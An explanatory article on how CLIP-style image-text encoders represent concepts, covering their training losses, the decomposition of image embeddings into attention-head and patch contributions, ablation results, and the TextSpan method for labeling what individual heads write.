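# How CLIP writes concepts into its image-text embedding space, and how they can be read out

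## CLIP, its shared embedding space and the parts that build it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a single space. CLIP places a photograph of a dog on a beach near the sentence "a dog on a beach" and far from the sentence "a plate of pasta". OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The training used no fixed list of categories, so anything CLIP represents about redness, beaches or the number two comes from the text that people put with their images.

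Each of the two networks outputs a vector called an embedding, and both kinds of embedding lie in the same space, called the shared space. In the largest of OpenAI's original transformer models, an embedding consists of 768 unlabeled numbers. Together, these numbers carry enough information to tell dog breeds apart or to find a picture from a typed description, so they must encode the concepts in some form. Researchers have tried to work out that form and to trace which parts of the image network produce it. Because sentences and pictures share a space, researchers can use words to label what the network computes, an advantage that most vision networks don't offer.

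### Two encoders and one loss

Training runs on batches of image-text pairs $(I_1, T_1), (I_2, T_2), \dots$ The image encoder $f$ and the text encoder $g$ process every item, and the training program scales each output to length 1, which gives $\mathbf{x}_i = f(I_i)/\|f(I_i)\|$ for the images and $\mathbf{y}_i = g(T_i)/\|g(T_i)\|$ for the texts. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a batch $\mathcal{B}$, the contrastive loss, in the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

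$$-\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction compares image $i$ with all the captions in the batch and gives the share assigned to its own caption. The second does the same for caption $i$ and all the images. Lowering the loss therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart. The scalar $t$, usually called the temperature or logit scale, is learned with the other parameters and sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the fractions.

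In an invented example, a photograph of a red ball on a beach is compared with three captions. The cosine similarities are 0.30 for "a red ball on a beach", 0.25 for "a beach at sunset" and 0.10 for "a plate of pasta". With $t = 50$, the first fraction gives the right caption a share of 0.92, the sunset 0.08 and the pasta almost nothing, and the image adds about 0.08 to the sum. With $t = 10$, the shares are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and the image adds 0.55. In both cases the sunset caption accounts for most of the remaining loss. Both captions mention a beach, so the model has to use the ball and its colour to tell them apart and lower the loss further. Training puts little pressure on the model to encode a property that seldom distinguishes captions.

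The formula also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given image, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call noisy and imperfect. If a batch contains two beach photographs, training pushes each one away from the other's caption, even when either caption would fit both.

After training, the same comparison works as a classifier. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the sentences, and assigns the image to the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. OpenAI's best model correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 categories. The best earlier zero-shot result was about 12%, according to Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) in *Reproducible scaling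 laws for contrastive language-image learning*. In their own tests, they average the embeddings of several templates for each class.

Zero-shot classification applies an ordinary linear classifier to the image embedding. Each class has a fixed weight vector, and the class score is the dot product of the image embedding with that vector. The classifier is unusual only in that the text encoder produces its weights from sentences. Most methods for reading concepts out of CLIP extend this technique.

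### From patches to an embedding

Most research on CLIP's internals uses models whose image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT). *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) described the model's parts in a way that later work has largely kept, including *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026). The numbers below are for ViT-L/14, the size that both papers study most closely. "L" stands for "large", and 14 is the side length of each image patch in pixels.

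The encoder first cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 square patches. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. One more learned vector, the class token, joins these 256 and starts out identical for every picture. Researchers call all 257 vectors tokens.

The tokens then pass through 24 layers. A layer does not overwrite its input. It computes a change and adds it, so that each token is a running sum of everything that the layers have added so far. The name for this running sum is the residual stream. If $Z^{l}$ stands for all the tokens after layer $l$, each layer performs two additions:

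$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

MSA is multi-head self-attention, and MLP is a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network. The model also normalises the tokens before each step, which the formula leaves out.

Attention is the only operation in these layers that moves information from one token to another. In ViT-L/14, each attention layer has 16 parallel heads whose outputs are added together. For a given receiving token, a head computes a weight for every token in the picture, which determines how much information comes from each. The weights sum to 1. The head also multiplies each token by a learned matrix, the same for all pictures, which determines what information is passed on. It then adds the weighted sum of the results to the receiving token. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a head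 that attends from the class token to a patch showing an apple, reads "redness" there and writes it to the class token.

The MLP processes each token separately. Each unit in its hidden layer, called a neuron, has its own fixed output vector. The more active a neuron is on a token, the more of its vector the MLP adds to that token.

After the last layer only the class token matters for the embedding. A learned matrix $P$ maps its 1,024 numbers to the 768 of the shared space:

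$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P\,\mathrm{ViT}(I)$$

where $\mathrm{ViT}(I)$ is the final state of the class token. Two consequences follow from this design. The class token carries nothing about the picture at the start, so every difference between the embeddings of two pictures must have reached it through attention heads at some point, even if MLPs reworked it afterwards. And because the final class token is a sum and $P$ is linear, the embedding is itself a sum of contributions from the individual parts, apart from the complication of normalisation.

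The text encoder is also a transformer, but it works on pieces of words, and each piece can receive information only from those before it. CLIP projects the final state of a marker at the end of the text into the shared space to produce the text embedding.

Five of OpenAI's eight original CLIP image encoders were instead ResNet-style convolutional networks, which slide learned filters over the image. Some early work on CLIP's neurons studied the channels of such a network.

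### Concepts as directions

A concept direction is a direction in the shared space along which embeddings vary as a concept is more or less present. For example, two photographs might differ only in the color of a ball, which is red in one and blue in the other. Subtracting the blue image's embedding from the red one's gives a vector. If many such pairs, with cars and dresses in place of balls, give roughly the same vector, then the space has a direction for "red rather than blue". A part of the network writes a concept when the vector it contributes has a component along the concept's direction.

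CLIP's training loss gives some reason to expect concepts to correspond to directions in the embedding space. The loss compares images and texts only through dot products of their embeddings, after scaling them to length 1. For "red" to help match pictures to captions, it has to shift the image embedding along some direction in which the embeddings of texts with and without "red" differ. But training doesn't guarantee that a given concept has a single direction, so this has to be tested by experiment.

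The same fact lets us use a text embedding to measure other vectors in the shared space. The dot product of a vector with the embedding of "a red object" measures how far the vector extends in the direction of that text. The vector can be a finished image embedding or the contribution of a single attention head. These measurements can be added. If three parts of the network contribute 0.12, 0.05 and −0.02 along "a red object", then together they contribute 0.15, and we can say that the first part supplied most of it.

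The embedding of a sentence is a crude measure of a single concept. The embedding of "a photo of a red ball" reflects the ball and the photograph as well as the colour, so an image's high similarity to it may have little to do with red. Subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a blue ball" removes much of what the two sentences have in common. The modality gap, which is the separation between the regions where image and text embeddings lie, also complicates the measurement. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes this gap in SigLIP models as well as in CLIP.

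A reading along a text direction also doesn't show whether the measured contribution affects CLIP's predictions. A head may write a little "red" into every embedding without ever changing which caption scores highest. Researchers test this with mean-ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with its average over many images. Gandelsman and colleagues average over the ImageNet validation images and measure the drop in zero-shot accuracy. The average is a better substitute than zero because a contribution usually contains a constant portion, the same for all images. Mean-ablation keeps this portion and removes only what varies from image to image. Setting the whole contribution to zero would also remove the constant, which would shift every embedding by the same amount and might lower accuracy for that reason alone.

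The test can understate a part's importance in two ways. Gandelsman and colleagues replace only the part's direct effect, which is what it adds to the embedding without passing through later layers, and leave those layers as they were. A part that mainly feeds later ones can therefore look unimportant. The test also measures accuracy on ImageNet, where the task is to identify an object's category, so removing a head's information about the number of objects or the lighting could reduce accuracy only slightly.

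### The models that recur

Nearly all the evidence comes from four families of models. OpenAI CLIP is the original, and its training set is private. OpenCLIP is an open-source replication, which Cherti and colleagues used to train models up to the size of ViT-g/14 on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2.32 billion English image-text pairs. SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, uses a different loss from CLIP. Its successor, SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds training tasks, including writing captions and predicting the features of hidden patches.

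| Family | Year | Training data | Vision transformer sizes | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy, size L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 2021 | 400 million pairs, private | B/32, B/16, L/14 | 75.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 2022 | LAION-2B, public | B/32, B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 | 75.2% |
| SigLIP | 2023 | WebLI, Google's web collection | B, L, So400m | 80.5% |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | WebLI, 10 billion images, texts in 109 languages | B (86 million parameters), L (303 million), So400m (400 million), g (1 billion) | 82.5% |

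The accuracies are for models that split an image into 256 patches. Those in the first two rows come from Cherti and colleagues, and the rest come from Tschannen and colleagues.

OpenAI's L/14 and the OpenCLIP model of the same size have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but they differ on other tasks. Given a caption from the COCO collection, OpenAI's model ranks the right photograph among its top five 61.1% of the time, compared with 71.1% for OpenCLIP's. Cherti and colleagues suspect the training data is the reason, because they found that batch size, the other main difference, did not explain how the two families diverge with scale. A finding about which concepts one of these models holds, or where, may therefore not apply to the other, so it matters which one an experiment used.

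SigLIP departs further from the original. In place of the competition between captions, its loss poses a yes-or-no question for every pairing in the batch:

$$-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j+b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned offset. Zhai and colleagues start $t$ at 10 and $b$ at −10, so the model initially predicts "no match" for every pair, which is sensible because nearly all pairs are false. The image encoder also ends differently. In SigLIP 2, which keeps SigLIP's architecture, a pooling layer with its own attention combines the final patch vectors into the embedding. Methods that follow the class token therefore need some adaptation to work with these models.

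### Where such encoders are used in 2026

CLIP and its relatives are still used for the tasks in the original paper, such as searching for images by text and labelling images without training examples. They are also used as components of larger systems. Some object detectors use a CLIP model to label the contents of each box they draw, and *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies household robots in which CLIP labels each object the camera picks out.

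CLIP's most widespread use is inside multimodal language models, the chatbots and agents that accept pictures. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls CLIP arguably the default vision component for these models, and by now this mostly means SigLIP or SigLIP 2. Google's open model Gemma 3 has a SigLIP encoder of 400 million parameters that stays frozen while the language model trains (*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, 2026). For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team started from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) picks a SigLIP 2 encoder of about 400 million parameters as representative of recent advanced models.

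These language models usually receive input derived from the vectors of individual patches rather than the finished embedding. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors per image. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one token for the language model, which also receives input from intermediate layers of the encoder. Knowing how a concept gets into the embedding therefore explains only part of the information a multimodal model can use.

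Some multimodal models do not use a CLIP-style pretrained encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and feeds image patches into the language model through a single matrix, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It and Inkling are the first large open-weight models to handle text, sound and images without separate encoders, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). Kimi K3 keeps an encoder but trains it from scratch together with the language model. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared such approaches using the same data and equal total computation. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as one with CLIP-style pretraining, while models without an encoder were worse at answering questions about images. CLIP-style pretraining may therefore prove unnecessary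 for new multimodal models, though Brown and colleagues note that most existing ones still rely on a pretrained encoder.

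## Splitting an image embedding into the contributions of layers, heads and patches

CLIP's embedding of an image is a sum of contributions from the parts of the network, because the layers only add to the class token and the projection into the shared space is linear. Gandelsman and colleagues derived this sum in 2023 and tested it on OpenCLIP models. Much of the later work on CLIP's attention heads starts from their formula.

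### Deriving the formula

After the first layer, the class token equals its starting value plus one vector from that layer's attention and one from its MLP. The second layer adds two more vectors, and so on up to the last layer $L$. Multiplying every term by the projection matrix $P$ moves the whole sum into the shared space:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\big]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\big]_{cls}$$

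The subscript "cls" selects the class token. In ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers, the right-hand side has 49 vectors. The first is the same for every picture, so any information about a particular picture must be in the other 48.

The attention terms split further. In the usual implementation, an attention layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one output matrix. As Gentile and colleagues spell out, cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the operation into a sum over heads. In ViT-L/14, each head first compresses a token from 1,024 numbers to 64, and its block of the output matrix then expands the 64 numbers back to 1,024. Multiplying these two matrices gives a single matrix for the head, $W_{VO}^{l,h}$. Since a head's output is also a weighted sum over tokens, the attention term becomes a double sum:

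$$\big[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\big]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token $i$ as it enters layer $l$, and $\alpha_i^{l,h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives it when the class token is the receiver. Token 0 is the class token itself and tokens 1 to $N$ are the patches. Projecting a single term of this sum gives the basic unit of the method:

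$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

This is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds to the embedding from token $i$. For one picture, ViT-L/14 produces 257 × 24 × 16 = 98,688 such vectors, which is too many to inspect singly. Researchers therefore add them up along the indices they don't need:

$$c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}, \qquad c_{\text{token}}^{i} = \sum_{l,h} c_{i,l,h}$$

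The first sum is the contribution of one head, which researchers start from when they give heads text labels. The second is the contribution of one patch, which they use to draw heat maps.

A patch's contribution comes from the token at that position, which by the later layers has taken in information from other parts of the image through earlier attention. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, note that the index refers to a token at the input of a component, not a region of the input image. The patch contributions add up to only the attention part of the embedding, because they leave out the MLP terms and the starting class token.

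### An example with four contributions

Suppose the shared space has two dimensions and a picture of a red ball on sand has only two patches, "ball" and "sand". The network has two heads, A and B, and nothing else contributes to the image embedding. The text "a red object" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Contribution | Vector | Dot product with "a red object" |
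|---|---|---|
| Head A, ball | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 |
| Head A, sand | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.02 |
| Head B, ball | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| Head B, sand | (0.2, −0.6) | −0.20 |
| Sum | (0.7, 0.0) | 0.56 |

The four dot products add up to 0.56, the dot product of the finished embedding. Head A contributes 0.72 to this total and head B contributes −0.16. The same total splits by patch into 0.74 from the ball and −0.18 from the sand.

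Cosine similarity does not divide up in this way, because it also depends on the length of the sum. The finished embedding has length 0.7, so its cosine similarity with the text is 0.56/0.7 = 0.80. Without head B's contribution from the sand, the sum would be (0.5, 0.6). The dot product would rise by exactly 0.20, to 0.76, while the cosine would rise from 0.80 to 0.97. This matters little when comparing several captions with one picture, since the picture's embedding has the same length in every comparison, but it matters more when comparing pictures with one another.

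### Layer normalization

The derivation so far skips a step. Many CLIP implementations apply layer normalization to the final class token $x$ just before the projection:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The step subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ (the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero). It then multiplies each number by its entry in the learned vector $\gamma$ and adds its entry in the learned vector $\beta$. Everything except the division fits easily into a sum of contributions, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for every picture. The division is harder to handle because contributions can reinforce or cancel each other, so $\sigma$ depends on all of them jointly and can't be split into a separate share for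 each.

Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the picture through the network, recording its $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and then treating both as fixed numbers. The normalization becomes a multiplication and a subtraction:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \left[\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\right]\odot x - \left[\frac{\mu\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}-\beta\right]$$

They absorb the first bracket into $P$ and divide the second equally among the $c_{i,l,h}$. The contributions then add up exactly to the picture's embedding, provided $\sigma$ comes from that same picture. A $\sigma$ from another picture, or an average over many, would rescale everything except $\beta$. The equal division is a convention, since nothing in the network assigns the second bracket to particular heads or patches.

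The network also normalizes the tokens before each attention layer and each MLP. The sum still holds because it uses only the layers' outputs, but the formula for $c_{i,l,h}$ should use the normalized version of the token $z_i^{l-1}$.

Gentile and colleagues study a head's weights without running the model on any images, so they have no $\sigma$ to record. They fold $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean into the head's matrices and ignore the division by $\sigma$, which changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is enough to find the directions a head can write, but not to measure how much the head adds to a given image's embedding.

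Fixing $\sigma$ causes a different problem when a researcher removes a contribution, because the real network would then recompute $\sigma$. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how removing one part lowers $\sigma$, so the normalization amplifies the remaining parts. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the discrepancy in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They computed each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token, once with $\sigma$ fixed and once with $\sigma$ recomputed. Across 1,000 text sequences, the two differed on average by 49% of the true effect's size. In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalization, the difference was zero.

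The error is probably smaller for zero-shot classification with CLIP, because CLIP scales the embedding to length 1 before comparing it with texts. This mostly cancels out a change in $\sigma$ that multiplies all the contributions by the same factor. Only their size relative to the constant $\beta$ changes. GPT-2's scores are not rescaled in this way after the normalization.

### Which direct effects matter

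To find out which terms of the sum carry useful information, Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated them in three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The table gives the resulting zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

| Direct effects replaced by their average | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| All MLPs | 67.04% | 74.12% | 76.30% |
| The class token's attention to itself | 69.37% | 74.38% | 76.89% |
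| Both | 67.32% | 73.87% | 76.29% |

Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs together lowers accuracy by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing the class token's attention to itself lowers it by about one point, so nearly all the useful attention terms come from patches. In ViT-B/16, accuracy was slightly higher with both replaced than with only the MLPs replaced, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.

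Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effects of all attention layers up to a cutoff, then moved the cutoff progressively later. Accuracy hardly changed until the cutoff reached the last four layers, then fell steeply. In ViT-L/14, those four layers hold 64 of the 384 heads, and most later work on individual heads concerns these 64.

In some other vision transformers, the direct effects are less concentrated in the late layers. Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated layers in six models, starting from the last. Accuracy on ImageNet soon fell to zero in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, which learns from images without text. In four models trained on ImageNet itself (DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT), it declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers had been ablated. They think the ImageNet-trained models hold the useful features redundantly across layers.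 ImageNet's labels can't be the whole explanation, because DINO trained on the images without them.

Because the contributions are concentrated in late layers, ablating almost any group of late heads is likely to do more damage than ablating a group of early ones. Tests of claims about particular heads need to control for this. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) does so by comparing the heads suspected of carrying demographic information with an equal number of random heads from the same layers, and repeats the comparison with ten random seeds. A comparison with random heads from the whole network would be much easier to pass.

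### What the direct effect leaves out

It would be a mistake to conclude from these ablations that the MLPs and the first 20 layers of ViT-L/14 do little. The formula for $c_{i,l,h}$ contains the token $z_i^{l-1}$, and that token is itself a running sum of what earlier layers wrote:

$$z_i^{l-1} = z_i^0 + \sum_{l'=1}^{l-1}\Big(\big[\mathrm{MSA}^{l'}(Z^{l'-1})\big]_i + \big[\mathrm{MLP}^{l'}(\hat{Z}^{l'})\big]_i\Big)$$

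Suppose an MLP in layer 12 detects that a patch is red and adds a vector encoding this to the patch's token. A head in layer 22 then copies this information to the class token. The split attributes the whole contribution to the head and none to the MLP, because an MLP's direct effect includes only what it adds to the class token. What MLPs add to the 256 patch tokens can reach the embedding only through later attention, so replacing the direct effects of all MLPs does not change these additions.

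The indirect effect of a part is the total change in the embedding from altering that part and letting all later layers respond. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured it for the MLP neurons of one late layer in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They replaced the activations of all these neurons with averages and ran the rest of the network as usual. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%, compared with about 63% in OpenAI's own tests of the intact model. When they removed only the neurons' second-order effects, the contributions that reach the embedding through later attention heads, accuracy fell to 29.6%.

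Removing one route in the second-order test did more harm than removing the neurons altogether. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. Many neurons encode the same concept, and when the later layers run again, they make up for part of the loss. In the second-order test, the later layers cannot compensate. The indirect effect therefore predicts the damage from disabling a part, but it can understate how much the intact network relies on that part.

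In ViT-B/32, the MLPs with the largest second-order effects come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the losses were smaller and spread over more layers. So in both models, late attention heads combine information that MLPs have already processed.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes what direct effects miss in language models, which share this architecture. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, and cancellation can even give the direct score the wrong sign. A later MLP can also turn a vector with no visible connection to the answer into one that points towards it. A learned linear correction could in principle account for the later heads but not the later MLPs, which are nonlinear. Both errors are worst for heads in early layers.

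The safest interpretation of the CLIP ablations is that most of the information about the image enters the class token, in its final form, through the last four attention layers. The ablations don't show where the network first detected a property such as the color red.

### Other encoders

The decomposition requires only residual additions and attention, so it applies to many models other than the three in the original experiments. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) built on it to study heads in six CLIP models of sizes B/32, B/16 and L/14. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) examined contributions to the residual stream in vision transformers and tested the resulting method on seven models and ten datasets. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) applies a split by heads to generative language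 models.

Balasubramanian and colleagues automated the derivation. Their program starts at the finished embedding and works backwards through the recorded computation, splitting each linear step into its summands until it reaches a nonlinear one. Researchers therefore don't have to derive a new formula for models such as Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image. Models like Swin and DINO have no text encoder, so their components' contributions don't lie in a space shared with text. To compare them with text, Balasubramanian and colleagues trained a linear map from each component's output to CLIP's space. They kept each map close to a rotation so that a feature that dominates a component's output still dominates it after mapping.

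CLIP's convolutional encoders allow a more limited version of this decomposition because their only attention layer is the last one, which pools the image into one vector. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits the embedding over the heads and positions of this layer. The layer has few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head handles several concepts and is hard to interpret. The paper then splits the contributions by pairs of one neuron and one head, and finds that a small set of pairs accounts for much of the accuracy.

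No head-by-head split of SigLIP or SigLIP 2 seems to have been published. SigLIP 2 pools its final patch tokens and has no class token for the layers to write to. One could still split the pooled vector over patches and trace each patch token back through the layers, but every layer would then contribute through all the patches. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) adapts three existing methods for explaining CLIP's outputs to SigLIP 2. One adaptation passes each patch's final state through the pooling layer separately, as if that patch had received all the attention. This gives a reading for each patch, but the readings do not add up to the embedding.

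The text encoder should be easier to split, since its embedding also comes from the final state of a single token, but no equivalent split seems to have been published for it either. The closest work uses causal tracing, which restores a single internal state in a disturbed run of the network and measures how much of the original output returns. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024) used it to trace words such as "not" through the text encoder. The position of the negating word mattered only in the early layers, and by layer 4 the processing had moved to the last two positions.

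*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) also found that an early layer was decisive, in the CLIP text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Restoring the output of the first attention layer at the last word of the subject was usually enough to bring back an image that matched the caption, but restoring later attention layers, such as the fifth or sixth, was not. A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found no single decisive layer in two other generators, one with a different text encoder and one that combines two CLIP text encoders. The result may depend on how a generator uses CLIP's text encoder as well as on the encoder itself.

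## Naming what each attention head writes

Splitting the embedding gives one vector per attention head for each image, but the vector's 768 numbers don't show which concept the head has written. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that describes a head with a short list of sentences. It collects the head's contributions to the embeddings of many images and looks for sentences whose embeddings point along the directions in which those contributions vary most. If a head writes one thing for red pictures and another for blue ones, its list should begin with a sentence that names a color.

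### How TextSpan chooses its sentences

TextSpan works on two matrices, $C$ and $R$. Each row of $C$ is the head's contribution $c_{\text{head}}$ to one image's embedding, and each row of $R$ is the embedding of one candidate sentence. The algorithm first projects each row of $R$ onto the space spanned by the rows of $C$, because the head writes nothing outside that space. Gandelsman and colleagues generated the 3,498 candidate sentences by asking ChatGPT for short, general descriptions of pictures, and then for more examples of patterns they noticed, such as colors and letters.

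The goal is a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $m$ sentences that explains as much of the variance in the head's output as possible:

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\big\|^2$$

Here $c_k$ is the contribution to image $k$, $c_{\text{avg}}$ is the average over all $K$ images, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the chosen sentences. If any direction were allowed, principal component analysis (PCA) would give the exact answer. No such formula exists when the directions must come from a fixed list, so TextSpan picks one sentence per round:

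1. Compute the dot product of every sentence with every contribution, $D = RC^{\top}$.
2. Pick the sentence whose dot products vary most across the images.
3. Remove the direction of that sentence from every row of $C$ and every row of $R$, then start again.

In an invented example, the shared space has two dimensions, the head has processed four pictures, and the pool has three sentences. The last three columns give the dot products.

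| Picture | Contribution | "a red object" (1, 0) | "a scarlet object" (0.96, 0.28) | "a round object" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | (3, 1) | 3 | 3.16 | 1 |
| Red cube | (3, −1) | 3 | 2.60 | −1 |
| Blue ball | (−3, 1) | −3 | −2.60 | 1 |
| Blue cube | (−3, −1) | −3 | −3.16 | −1 |
| Variance | | 9 | 8.37 | 1 |

TextSpan picks "a red object" in the first round. Removing its direction sets the first coordinate of every vector to zero, which leaves (0, 1) for both balls and (0, −1) for both cubes. "A scarlet object" becomes (0, 0.28), while "a round object" stays the same. In the second round their variances are 0.08 and 1, so TextSpan picks "a round object".

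The second sentence on a list is therefore not the second-best description of the head. "Scarlet" came a close second in the first round, then dropped out because "red" had already covered nearly all of it. The short length of its remainder also matters, because if the algorithm rescaled every remainder to length 1, "scarlet" would become (0, 1) and tie with "round". A head that writes shape might then be labeled with a color.

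The variance also ignores sign. The sentence "a blue object" at (−1, 0) would have tied with "a red object", so a label identifies an axis but not which end of it the head writes more often. The list also omits whatever the head adds equally to every picture, because a constant has no variance.

### The roles in ViT-L/14

Gandelsman and colleagues ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They count layers and heads from zero, so these are layers 20 to 23. For some heads, the first few sentences TextSpan picks are all about one property.

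| Head | Apparent role | Two of its first five sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | Color | "A charcoal gray color", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 10" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | "An isosceles triangle", "A sphere" |
| Layer 22, head 0 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with quilted fabric patterns" |
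| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter T" |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geographic location | "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 2 | Kind of place | "Urban subway station", "Cozy home interior" |
| Layer 20, head 3 | Unclear | "Image snapped in Spain", "A breeze" |

More than one head usually writes a given property. Heads 0 and 9 of layer 21 and head 10 of layer 22 also have mostly colors on their lists, and at least three heads have mostly countries and regions. Basile and colleagues also found letter-reading heads in the late layers. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) follows up on this result in studying how CLIP handles writing in pictures.

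A head's name can be narrower than its list of sentences. The "counting" head's list mixes the number of subjects in a picture with pictures of numerals. Basile and colleagues found this head highly active on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). Each MNIST picture contains a single digit, so counting objects wouldn't help tell the pictures apart. The head seems to write something about numbers in general, including numerals.

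Many heads have lists like the one in the last row of the table. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that several heads may have a clear role only in combination. TextSpan can't distinguish these cases because it returns sentences for any head.

### How much of the embedding the sentences rebuild

To check that the lists capture what the heads write, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution with its projection onto that head's sentences and mean-ablated everything else in the sum. With 60 sentences per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Mean-ablating the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by about one point, so the sentences don't account for all of the loss.

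This result is weaker evidence than it looks. A head in ViT-L/14 compresses its input to 64 numbers before writing, so its contributions vary in at most 64 of the 768 dimensions of the shared space. Any 60 independent directions within that 64-dimensional space, even random ones, would leave out only four dimensions, whatever the sentences mean.

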